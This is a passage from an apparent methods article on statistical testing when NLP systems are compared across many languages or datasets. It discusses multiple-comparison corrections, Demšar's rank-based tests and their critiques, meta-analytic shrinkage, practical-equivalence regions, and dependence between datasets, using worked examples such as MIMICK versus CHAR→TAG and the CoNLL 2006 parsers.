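If a researcher had planned to look only for languages where MIMICK is better and had used one-sided p-values, they would find the same three languages with the Holm procedure, and those three plus Russian with Benjamini–Hochberg.

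The same problem affects Dror and colleagues' comparison of word2vec and GloVe word embeddings on 12 word similarity datasets. The Holm procedure selects six datasets, including YP-130, the only one of the 12 on which GloVe scored higher.

Pinter and colleagues made a more modest claim, that MIMICK does better than CHAR→TAG in several languages when training data are scarce. With the full training sets, CHAR→TAG does better in 22 of the 23 languages, all except Kazakh, whose training set has fewer than 5,000 words. Even a correct list of the languages in which a method is better therefore applies only to the training conditions of the experiment.

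The MIMICK paper's own significance tests compare MIMICK with a tagger that ignores spelling, not with CHAR→TAG. Its table prints significant improvements in bold and significant losses in italics. This convention would have exposed the error in the later analysis.

### Eleven strategies in simulation

Ian Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses simulations to examine how the choice of procedure affects power, comparing eleven strategies, including no correction. The paper introduces evalstats, a free program that analyses the results of AI evaluations, and the simulations determine which methods it uses by default.

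Each simulated evaluation compares 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts on the same test set and tests every pair. The scores are pass or fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5, and the test sets have 15 to 1,000 items. Arawjo ran 500 repetitions of each combination and reports results for the ten actual corrections. The table shows averages for continuous scores. Power here means the share of runs in which the truly best model differs significantly from every other model.

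| Procedure | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Joint bootstrap | 3.0% | 39.4% |
| Max-T | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Most of the differences in power are small. Changing from Bonferroni to Holm adds about one percentage point, and changing from Holm to Shaffer adds about one more. The pattern is similar for pass-or-fail scores, where power is 21.0% for Bonferroni, 21.9% for Holm, 22.8% for Shaffer and 26.0% for Benjamini–Hochberg, but only 7.8% for Friedman–Nemenyi.

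Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical error rates, as they should when all the models are equal, because they use the same threshold for the first rejection. The error column is misleading for Benjamini–Hochberg, which seems to have the most power without a higher error rate. The false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same when all the models are equal, but when some differ, Benjamini–Hochberg loosens its thresholds and its family-wise error rate can exceed 5%. Arawjo includes it only for reference.

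Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for test sets of at least 30 items. This procedure resamples the items to estimate how the test results vary together, so it can use looser thresholds when those results are strongly correlated. It is unreliable on very small test sets. On pass-or-fail data from real benchmarks, its error rate was 7.8% with 10 items, compared with 0.4% for Holm. For fewer than 30 items, or where some model has fewer than five passes or five failures, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure.

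Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between pairs. If model A differs from model B, then model C cannot be equal to both. Once a researcher rejects equality for one of the three pairs, at most one of the other two can be equal, so the researcher can test both at 0.05, whereas Holm's procedure would use 0.025 for the next one.

These gains do not apply when two methods are compared on many languages. A difference between two taggers on Tamil does not logically imply anything about Czech, so Shaffer's procedure becomes identical to Holm's. If the languages have independent test sets, there is also no correlation for Romano–Wolf to use. Holm is therefore a sensible default for comparing two methods on separate datasets, since the more complicated procedures add little.

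### Which tests belong to one family?

Every correction depends on the number of tests in the family, which is the set of tests that share one error limit. Researchers cannot decide which tests belong in a family on statistical grounds alone.

The tagger comparison has 23 tests if the family includes only MIMICK and CHAR→TAG with small training sets. But Pinter and colleagues evaluated four main taggers, which form six pairs. Their main results cover two tasks, labelling parts of speech and labelling features such as case and tense, each with training sets of 5,000 words and with the full data. Testing every pair in these results would give up to 6 × 2 × 2 × 23 = 552 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00009, even without the other training set sizes they tried. Indonesian would then miss the threshold by a wide margin and Tamil narrowly, leaving four of the six languages.

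The family can also shrink. If researchers had split the 23 languages across four papers, with at most six languages in each, the threshold within a paper would be at least 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. Russian, with a p-value of 0.0081, would pass, although the data would be the same. Critics of correction use cases like this to argue that the choice of family is arbitrary.

Demšar recommends choosing which comparisons to test based on the research question. In the example with decision trees, a researcher who wants to know whether tuning improves the original program needs three tests, and Holm's procedure finds two improvements. Comparing all four versions with one another requires six tests. The smallest p-value, 0.016, is then above 0.05 / 6, so no difference is significant. Demšar advises against testing all pairs when the question is whether a new method beats existing ones.

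This rule works only if the researcher fixes the question before seeing the results. Otherwise, the researcher can use it to justify choosing the smallest convenient family. In Arawjo's example, eight models and five prompts form 40 configurations, which make 780 pairs. Anyone who looks through all 780 pairs and reports the largest difference has used a family of 780 comparisons, even if the paper reports a smaller one.

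When a method is tested on many languages, a reasonable family is all the tests from which the authors could have drawn their claim. If they report in the abstract that their tagger is better on Czech, and chose Czech because of its good result, the family includes every language tested. If they had set out to build a Czech tagger and used the other languages only as background, one test at 0.05 is enough.

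### The case for not correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine correction altogether in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that correction reduces false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also objected to its assumption that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. Scientists study nature because they expect to find regularities, and in his view they should not penalize themselves for following leads that may turn out to be wrong.

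Part of this argument fits NLP well, because two different taggers almost never have exactly the same accuracy on a language, so it is unrealistic to assume that all 23 differences are zero. But a researcher can still name the wrong winner. When the true difference is close to zero, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives the worse tagger a significant win almost 2.5% of the time, and these errors accumulate over many languages like other false wins.

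Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991). They agreed with him when the only aim is to report and interpret data, provided that researchers give up the usual error-rate interpretation of their statistics. When the results are used to make a set of decisions, they recommended adjusting the estimates themselves, as multilevel models also do. Choosing a tagger for each of 23 languages is such a set of decisions.

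Printing the full table does not replace a correction, although some argue that it does because readers can see how many tests there were. If two taggers were equal on 23 languages, about one result would be significant at the 0.05 level, so readers who see 11 can tell that luck does not explain them all. They still cannot tell which ones luck does explain, and they can make their own correction only if the table gives exact p-values. Pinter and colleagues printed all their accuracies but marked significance only at the 0.01 level, so readers cannot tell whether a result would pass Holm's first threshold of 0.0022. Authors also select which results to put in the abstract, and many readers read only that.

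Another option is to use the same stricter cut-off for every test, however many there are. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?* (2014), Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues estimated that NLP needs a cut-off of about 0.0025 to keep the risk of false positives below 5%, even with perfect measures and unbiased data. They therefore did not control the family-wise error rate, which would require a cut-off that depends on the number of tests.

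A cut-off of 0.05 may be too lenient even for single tests. Suppose that one in ten new methods is a real improvement, the others are exactly equal to the old method, and tests at the 0.05 level have 80% power. Then 36% of declared wins are false. A cut-off of 0.0025 reduces this share to about 6%, but it also reduces the power to 37%.

For the 23 languages, 0.0025 is close to the Bonferroni threshold and selects the same six languages. The two thresholds are equal when there are 20 datasets. But if two methods are equally good and are compared on 100 independent datasets, a fixed cut-off of 0.0025 would produce at least one false win 22% of the time.

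## Tests that treat each dataset as one observation

The procedures for counting and naming improvements apply only to the datasets that researchers have tested. A company that wants to use a new tagger on Danish, a language nobody has tried it on, needs to know whether the tagger does better on languages in general. Dror and colleagues trace this question to Thomas Dietterich, who asked in 1998 which of two learning algorithms would be more accurate on data from new domains.

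When a researcher compares two taggers on Czech, each sentence is an observation, so a larger test set gives more power. In the tests that Demšar recommended in 2006, each dataset is a single observation, so the difference on Czech counts once, whether the test set has 300 sentences or 30,000. These tests assume that each score is reliable and account only for how the difference varies from one dataset to another. The sample size is the number of datasets, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

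### An example with 14 datasets

Demšar compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. The tuned version tries nine values for the minimum number of training examples in each leaf and keeps the best, while the original sets no minimum. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Original | Tuned | Difference | Rank |
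|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
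| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumour | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheumatism | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

The sign test uses only the number of wins. If the two versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning on any dataset, and the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution. Demšar splits the two ties evenly, which gives the tuned version 11 wins out of 14, and calls this significant at the 0.05 level because a table of critical values gives 11 as the minimum. The table is labeled as two-sided, but its values are for a one-sided test. The probability of 11 or more wins is 470/16,384, or 2.9%, so the two-sided p-value is 5.7%, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires 12 wins.

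The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative size of the differences. WMT applies it to segments within one language pair, and Demšar applies it to whole datasets. The last column of the table ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The ranks of the tuned version's wins add up to 91.5 and those of its losses to 10.5. Each side also gets half of the ranks for the two ties, so the sums are 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum, T, is at most 21, so this result passes easily. For more than about 25 datasets, researchers can use a normal approximation:

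z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

The result is significant if z is below −1.96. Here z is −2.54, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.01.

Both tests need at least six datasets to reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level. Winning on all of five datasets gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, and winning on all of six gives 0.031. With 11 languages, the median among papers that claim typological diversity, a system needs at least ten wins to pass the two-sided sign test.

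### Why not average the scores?

Demšar's main objection to averages is that scores on different datasets may not be comparable. A two-point gain removes about a fifth of the errors of a parser that is 90.7% accurate on Japanese, but only about a twentieth of the errors of one that is 63.2% accurate on Turkish. An average treats the two gains as equal. It also lets an excellent result on one dataset make up for poor results on many others. Demšar allows an exception for groups of related problems, such as text mining tasks with similar properties. The CoNLL parsing average arguably qualifies, since every test set has the same task and measure.

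The paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero, so it has the same weaknesses. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to be normally distributed, and that is too few datasets to check whether they are. Outliers are a further problem because they increase the estimated variation. In the C4.5 example, the t-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.014. If the tuned version's gain on lymphography were 0.200 instead of 0.063, its average gain would rise from 0.016 to 0.025, but the p-value would also rise, to 0.095, and the result would no longer be significant. The Wilcoxon result would stay the same, because the gain on lymphography would still be the largest difference, with rank 14.

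Demšar also compared the tests on real data by drawing ten datasets from a collection of forty, 1,000 times for each setting. The Wilcoxon test almost always found more significant differences than the t-test, and the sign test found the fewest. Nobody knows the true answer for these datasets, so the experiment could not measure how often each test was wrong, and the Wilcoxon test's extra rejections may not be an advantage.

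### A thousand small wins

Demšar argues that counting only significant wins makes a comparison less reliable, because it puts an arbitrary threshold between the results that count and those that don't. Some researchers count this way because they think the other wins may be due to chance. In Demšar's example, algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but if the algorithms were equally good, the probability of A winning all 1,000 would be about 1 in 10^301, yet the count of significant wins would be zero.

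Dror and colleagues also reject the naive count, mainly because it can produce false wins, while Demšar objects mainly that it discards evidence. Mate's results support Demšar's point, since it leads Redshift on all seven datasets but only two of the leads are significant. Seven wins out of seven give a two-sided p-value of 0.016 under both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test, which is fairly strong evidence that Mate is generally better on genres like these.

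The argument does not justify counting bold figures without a test. The invented tagger from the first table wins on five of seven languages, but its rank sums are 21 and 7, which give a two-sided p-value of 0.30. Many small wins can also come from something other than a better method, such as the temperature setting that put Qwen at a disadvantage against Aya.

### Do these tests look for a difference on just one dataset?

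Demšar's tests do not use the variation within each dataset, so they cannot determine whether the difference between two algorithms is significant on any single dataset. Dror and colleagues write that the tests check whether the difference is significant on at least one dataset, which is a poor description of them.

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives a counterexample. Algorithm A scores 50% on ten datasets and 80% on another ten, while algorithm B scores 80% on the first ten and 50% on the others. With test sets of any reasonable size, each 30-point gap would be overwhelming evidence that the algorithms differ on that dataset. Yet the sign test, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test all give a p-value of 1, because neither algorithm is better overall.

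The description by Dror and colleagues is true in one limited sense. If two methods were equally good on every dataset, these tests would rarely reject the null hypothesis, so a rejection does imply a difference on at least one dataset. But the tests are designed to detect a general tendency. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, explain that a rejection by the signed-rank test means concluding that the median difference in the population of datasets is not zero. The test for an improvement on at least one dataset is the partial conjunction test with u = 1.

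Dror and colleagues are right that Demšar's tests don't show how many datasets a method is better on, or which ones. The two approaches can therefore give different results without contradicting each other. MIMICK is more accurate than CHAR→TAG on 13 of 23 languages, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.68 in the sign test and no sign that either is better in general. The Holm procedure still finds three languages on which MIMICK is better and three on which CHAR→TAG is. The two best parsers from CoNLL 2006 are even closer, with Wilcoxon rank sums of 34 and 32 when Danish is left out because their printed scores are equal.

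### Comparing several methods by their average ranks

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the k methods on each dataset, with rank 1 for the best, and computes each method's average rank over the N datasets. If all the methods were equally good, these averages would all be close to (k + 1)/2. With R_j for the average rank of method j, the test statistic is:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

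This statistic is somewhat conservative, so Demšar converts it:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

Demšar extends the C4.5 example to four versions. Their average ranks are 3.143 for the original, 2.000 with a tuned leaf size, 2.893 with a tuned confidence setting, and 1.964 with both tuned. The formulas give χ² = 9.28 and F = 3.69. F exceeds its critical value of 2.85, so at least two of the versions differ.

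To find out which ones, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The value of q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. For four methods at the 0.05 level it is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap in the example is only 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two methods, even though the Friedman test detects a difference among the four.

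García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, advise against the Nemenyi test because it misses too many differences. They compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which gives ten pairs. The Nemenyi test found four significant differences, the Holm procedure five, Shaffer's procedure six and the Bergmann–Hommel procedure eight. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure considers only the combinations of equal pairs that are logically possible, which for five classifiers means 51 of 1,024. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classifiers. Nine classifiers give about 69 billion combinations to sort through, of which 21,146 are possible.

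However, all four procedures start from the same average ranks, and Benavoli and two colleagues object to using these because the gap between two methods' average ranks depends on which other methods are in the experiment. When the researchers add three more algorithms to their example with A and B, the average ranks of A and B move 1.5 apart. This exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so A and B count as significantly different, although their scores have not changed and are perfectly balanced.

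The same thing can happen when a paper tests a new method together with weaker variants of it, a common practice in NLP. Suppose a paper compares an old method with a new one and three weaker variants on 20 datasets, and the old and new methods each win on ten. The new method comes second on the ten datasets where the old method wins, but the old method comes last on the other ten because the variants also beat it. The average ranks are therefore 1.5 for the new method and 3.0 for the old one. This difference of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference for five methods, 1.36, so the paper could report a significant improvement even though each method beat the other on ten datasets.

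Adding algorithms to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two others. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test had 94% power to detect the difference between two algorithms. After the researchers added three much better algorithms, the average-rank test had only 4.6% power for the same pair. The additional algorithms did not change the gap between the two, but they more than doubled the critical difference.

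Benavoli and colleagues found the problem in real results too. They compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, alongside each of the ten possible pairs drawn from five other classifiers. The average-rank test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes with seven of those pairs and none with the other three. The Wilcoxon test uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared, so its p-value is 0.0002 every time. They recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test and then correcting for the number of pairs. This is better advice than García and Herrera's, because a more powerful correction does not help if the p-values depend on which other classifiers are included.

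### How large is the improvement?

A significant Wilcoxon result does not measure how much a company would gain by switching to a new tagger. *Estimating effect size across datasets* (Søgaard, 2013) proposes estimating the gain with meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine the results of several studies. Unlike a plain average, which weights every dataset equally, meta-analysis gives less weight to datasets with noisy results.

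The simplest version, the fixed effects model, assumes that the true gain is the same on every dataset. If T_i is the observed gain on dataset i and v_i is its variance, the estimate is:

T = Σw_i T_i / Σw_i, where w_i = 1/v_i

The 95% confidence interval is T ± 1.96 × √(1/Σw_i). The random effects model allows the true gain to differ between datasets. It estimates the variance of the true gains, τ², and weights each dataset by 1/(v_i + τ²).

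The choice between a fixed effects and a random effects model can decide the conclusion. Søgaard compared naive Bayes with another classifier on 25 problems built from a collection of newsgroup posts, measuring the relative reduction in errors. The fixed effects interval was 3.9% to 5.2%, which clearly favours naive Bayes. The random effects interval was −6.5% to 6.6%, which includes zero. However, Søgaard describes the two estimates as only slightly different, while the midpoint of the second interval is close to zero, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. The random effects model is much easier to defend when the datasets are different languages or genres, because a method rarely brings the same gain on all of them.

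Søgaard then tested how well each estimate predicts the average gain on five other datasets. When the estimates were based on five newsgroup problems, the mean error was 16.6 percentage points for the plain average and 3.5 for the fixed effects estimate. With 15 problems, the errors were nearly equal, at 8.1 and 8.0. These are means of signed errors, so errors in opposite directions may partly cancel.

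On results from the CoNLL 2006 parsing task, the advantage of meta-analysis was small throughout, and significant only when Søgaard used seven languages as evidence. Søgaard also reports a test with nine, but there were only 12 results per parser, so at least two of the five test languages must also have been used as evidence. The case for meta-analysis as a better predictor therefore rests mainly on the newsgroup problems.

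The random effects model can also improve the estimate for each dataset. If M is the model's average gain, the new estimate for dataset i is:

M + τ²/(τ² + v_i) × (T_i − M)

This moves every observed gain towards the average and moves noisy ones the most. Statisticians call it shrinkage. The table shows its effect on the invented taggers from the first section, using standard errors (the square roots of the variances) calculated from the p-values.

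| Language | Observed lead | Standard error | Lead after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | +0.3 | 0.37 | +0.29 |
| English | +0.1 | 0.33 | +0.16 |
| Finnish | +2.4 | 0.87 | +0.71 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 0.48 | +0.06 |
| Hindi | +0.8 | 0.46 | +0.53 |
| Turkish | +0.4 | 0.42 | +0.34 |
| Vietnamese | −0.6 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

The random effects estimate of the average lead is 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.75, compared with a plain average of 0.46. The estimate of τ is 0.44. The lead on Finnish falls from 2.4 to 0.7 because its result is the noisiest and lies far from the others. Shrinkage is thus another way to deal with multiple comparisons. It reduces the extreme results that are most likely to be partly due to chance, rather than requiring a smaller p-value. Greenland and Robins recommended this kind of adjustment for sets of decisions.

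Corani and colleagues use shrinkage in a Bayesian hierarchical (or multilevel) model. One level describes how the true differences vary across datasets, and the other describes how measured results vary around the true difference on each dataset. They prove that shrinkage lowers the average squared error of the estimates across all the datasets, even when results on the same dataset are correlated. The estimate for a particular dataset can still get worse. If the new tagger is truly 2.4 points better on Finnish, perhaps because it handles long inflected words well, then an estimate of 0.7 is much too low. To limit this problem, the model uses a Student distribution, which allows for a few datasets that are very different from the rest.

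### When is a difference too small to matter?

In 2006, Demšar defended significance tests as a useful check if researchers run them correctly and interpret them cautiously. Ten years later, Demšar and three co-authors called for machine learning researchers to abandon these tests (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016, *Time for a Change*). They argue that two classifiers never have exactly the same accuracy, so a researcher with enough data can always reject the null hypothesis. In one of their examples, which compares two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset, the p-value falls from 0.077 with 15 of the measurements to 0.048 with all 100, although the differences between the classifiers are well below one percentage point.

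They propose instead defining a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and computing the probability that the true difference lies inside it. A p-value does not give this probability.

Corani and colleagues use a default range of one percentage point in either direction. Six of Mate's seven leads over Redshift fall within it. Mate is significantly better by the Wilcoxon test, but someone who accepts the default could reasonably consider the two parsers interchangeable on most of these genres. The right range depends on the use. Half a point may be irrelevant to a small company but valuable to one that parses billions of sentences. In an established task, most progress may also come from gains of less than one point.

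When a significance test finds no significant difference between algorithms, they may be equally good or the test may be too weak. Setting a limit below which differences don't matter in practice can settle the question. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, followed Demšar's procedure and found no significant differences among the three best algorithms. Wainer then used a Bayesian analysis with a limit of 0.0112 on differences in error rate, and found that the differences among the three are very probably too small to matter.

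The hierarchical model also predicts the outcome on the next dataset. It draws 4,000 plausible versions of the population of datasets, given the results so far. For each version, it computes the probability that method A will be better by more than the limit, that B will be, and that the difference will fall in between, then records the most likely outcome. If the same outcome is most likely in more than 95% of the versions, the researchers declare a result.

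This 95% is easy to misread. Suppose that in every version the probabilities are 30% for A, 30% for B and 40% for practical equivalence. Equivalence is then the most likely outcome in all 4,000 versions, so the procedure declares the methods equivalent, even though there is a 60% chance that they will differ by more than the limit on the next dataset. Papers that use the method should therefore report these probabilities too. For the invented taggers, the random effects estimates imply about a 71% chance that the new tagger will be better on another language of the same kind, and about a 92% chance that the difference will be less than one point in either direction.

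### Are the languages a random sample?

Every such prediction depends on the new dataset being "of the same kind" as those tested. As Søgaard notes, the Wilcoxon test assumes that the datasets are independent random draws from one population. The hierarchical model needs a similar assumption to predict the result on a new dataset. Researchers almost never draw languages at random. They use languages that have test data, which usually exist because the language has many speakers, a wealthy state or an active group of linguists.

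Eight of the 12 compulsory languages in CoNLL 2006, for example, are Indo-European, and four of those are Germanic, but fewer than a tenth of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are Indo-European.

| Languages | Average lead of McDonald's team over Nivre's |
|---|---|
| 8 Indo-European | +0.65 |
| 4 others (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish) | −1.08 |
| All 12 | +0.08 |

McDonald's team came first because two thirds of the languages were Indo-European. If the Indo-European share had been below 62%, with the same averages for the two groups, Nivre's team would have won. Four languages are too few to establish that Nivre's parser is better outside the Indo-European family, particularly since this split was chosen after seeing the results. But the example shows that a general ranking can depend on the mix of languages as well as on the parsers.

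To create differences between algorithms in experiments, Demšar deliberately made datasets that favoured one algorithm more likely to enter the sample. At one setting, a dataset on which that algorithm led by five points was about twice as likely to be drawn as one on which it trailed by five. Demšar remarks that doing this in a real evaluation would be cheating. Researchers can introduce the same bias unintentionally if they develop a method on familiar languages and then test it on similar ones. Choosing datasets to report because of their results is worse. Someone who reported only ten of the 13 languages on which MIMICK leads could claim ten wins out of ten and correctly calculate a two-sided p-value of 0.002, but that p-value would be meaningless.

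Many researchers try to solve the problem by choosing typologically diverse languages. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* found that papers claiming typological diversity share no definition of it and vary greatly in how diverse their languages are. It also found that a skewed choice of languages can make multilingual performance look better than it is. A diverse set is more likely to reveal where a method fails, but it is not a random sample. If a researcher picks one language from each of 12 families, the average describes families rather than languages or speakers, because a family with two languages counts as much as one with a thousand.

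The researcher therefore has to say which population the claim is about. A company might weight each language by how many of its customers speak it, while a linguist might want every language to count equally. The same scores can favour different methods under these two weightings, and a significance test cannot show which weighting to use.

Sometimes researchers have a list of every language they want to draw conclusions about. EMMA-500's developers tested their model on 199 of the 546 languages it supports. If they had drawn 30 of the 546 at random and paid for test data in each, a sign test or a random effects estimate would have supported a claim about all 546, even with far fewer languages tested. Without random sampling, a test across datasets only supports claims about languages that resemble the tested ones, and the researcher has to argue separately that the company's Danish texts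 resemble the tested data.

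## When datasets are not independent evidence

Results on different datasets can agree because the datasets have something in common. When they do, a new tagger's wins on ten languages may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent wins. A company that sees these results will probably count them as ten pieces of evidence, and Fisher's method and the sign test across datasets also assume that the results are independent.

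### Why results agree

The simplest reason datasets are not independent evidence is that they share items. Dror and colleagues compared word2vec and GloVe on 12 word similarity datasets. Each dataset contains word pairs that people rated for similarity, and the score measures how well the embeddings reproduce those ratings. One dataset, WS-353, is the union of two others, WS-353-SIM and WS-353-REL, so every word pair in it counts at least twice.

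Their comparison of two review classifiers has 12 setups but only four test sets of 2,000 reviews each, so three setups share each test set. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the newer classifier, AE-SCL-SR, over the older one, MSDA.

| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on DVDs | Tested on electronics | Tested on kitchen appliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | +2.75 | +2.20 | +1.25 |
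| DVDs | +1.25 | – | +3.10 | +2.85 |
| Electronics | −0.70 | +3.50 | – | +0.05 |
| Kitchen appliances | +2.95 | +4.90 | +1.60 | – |

The average lead is 3.7 points on DVDs and between 1.2 and 2.3 on the other test sets. If the 2,000 DVD reviews happen to suit AE-SCL-SR, all three results in that column benefit.

Datasets are more loosely connected when they involve translating the same text into different languages. Of the 16 language pairs that people judged at WMT25, 13 start from the same collection of English texts. A system may mistranslate a sentence into every language because it misunderstands the English in an amateur story or is misled by an error in the automatic transcript of a video clip. WMT25 also included Serbian twice, once in each script.

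Related languages can favour the same method because they have similar grammar. At CoNLL 2006, McDonald's team had its two largest leads over Nivre's on Slovene and Czech, which are both Slavic. But language family doesn't reliably predict which method will do better. McDonald's team led by 1.0 points on Spanish but trailed by 0.8 on Portuguese, and led by 1.5 on German but trailed by 2.0 on Swedish.

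Results can also depend on one trained model. Dror and colleagues compared two kinds of word embeddings on 12 word similarity datasets, using one trained set of each kind. A different training run or training text could shift all 12 scores, so the results are stronger evidence about these two sets than about the methods that produced them. Similarly, a single temperature setting inflated Aya's lead over Qwen in all four languages that Kreutzer and colleagues retested.

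Finally, researchers may score every dataset with the same automatic measure. A system that exploits a weakness in that measure can then raise its scores on all of them, as probably happened at WMT25.

Dror and colleagues' rule for independence excludes datasets that share items or are transformed versions of one another. It arguably excludes translations too, but it would count test sets in 12 languages as independent even if they were all used with one model and one measure. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. If the claim is only that one trained model scores higher than another on this measure, chance comes from the choice of test items, and separate test sets are independent. A claim that the method is better, or that people would prefer its output, also depends on the shared model and measure, which an ordinary p-value doesn't account for.

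### Why false wins arrive together

If two methods are equally good on 33 datasets and each test has a 5% error rate, the expected number of false wins is 0.05 × 33 = 1.65, regardless of how the datasets depend on one another. If all 33 were copies of one dataset, there would be 33 false wins 5% of the time and none otherwise. The table shows cases between this extreme and independence, assuming that the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

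| Correlation | Probability of at least one false win | Average number of false wins when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 33 |

Positive correlation makes a researcher less likely to see any false wins, but a researcher who does see one tends to see several. With 33 datasets, the probability of ten or more false wins is about three in a million if the datasets are independent and about 4% if the correlation is 0.5. Ten significant wins are therefore very strong evidence of a real improvement if the datasets are independent, but much weaker evidence if they are correlated to this degree.

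Dependence also weakens the sign test. If two methods are equally good, the new one has a 1 in 128 chance of leading on all of seven independent datasets. If its leads on the datasets have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Each lead is then the sum of a random error shared by all seven datasets and a separate error of the same typical size. The new method leads on every dataset only if the shared error, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all seven separate errors. The probability of this is 1/8, because the eight values are independent draws from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the smallest.

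Dror and colleagues simulated a mixture of independent and dependent datasets. They generated 100 p-values for two methods that perform equally well everywhere. Of the underlying test statistics, 34 were independent, 33 had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and 33 had a correlation of 0.5. Over 1,000 runs, the three counts exceeded the true number of improvements, zero, at these rates:

| Count | Share of runs above zero |
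|---|---|
| Naive | 94.3% |
| Bonferroni | 4.6% |
| Fisher | 23.4% |

Fisher's count should exceed zero in at most 5% of runs, but here it did so almost five times as often. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all 100 p-values, so it treats one piece of luck shared by 33 datasets as 33 separate pieces of evidence. The Bonferroni count stays within its limit because its guarantee doesn't depend on independence.

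Unlike the preprint's figures for 100 independent domains, these rates seem to include runs with a count of exactly one. By direct calculation, the naive rate here should be between 94% and 96%, depending on whether the two correlated groups share the same random variation, and the Bonferroni rate should be about 4%. Under independence, the correct rates are 99.4% for the naive count, 4.9% for Bonferroni and 5% for Fisher, so only Fisher's error rate rises when datasets are dependent.

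### Counts for reviews and word similarity

Dror and colleagues applied all three counts to the two comparisons with shared test items.

| Comparison | Significance level | Naive | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, 12 setups | 0.05 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Product reviews, 12 setups | 0.01 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Word similarity, 12 datasets | 0.05 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Word similarity, 12 datasets | 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

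They recommend the Bonferroni count for both comparisons and conclude that the other two counts may be too optimistic. The recommendation is right, but the simulation supports the conclusion better than these examples do.

The p-values in the review comparison are two-sided. For example, with training on electronics and testing on kitchen appliances, AE-SCL-SR classified one more review correctly than MSDA did, but the p-value is 0.95, which is too high for a one-sided test of whether AE-SCL-SR is better. Halving the p-values for the 11 setups where AE-SCL-SR leads, to match the one-sided hypotheses, raises the Bonferroni count at the 0.05 level from 6 to 10, the same as the naive count. At the 0.01 level, the counts still differ, with 9 for the naive count and 5 for Bonferroni. The published Fisher count of 10 also seems to be an error, since the printed p-values give 9.

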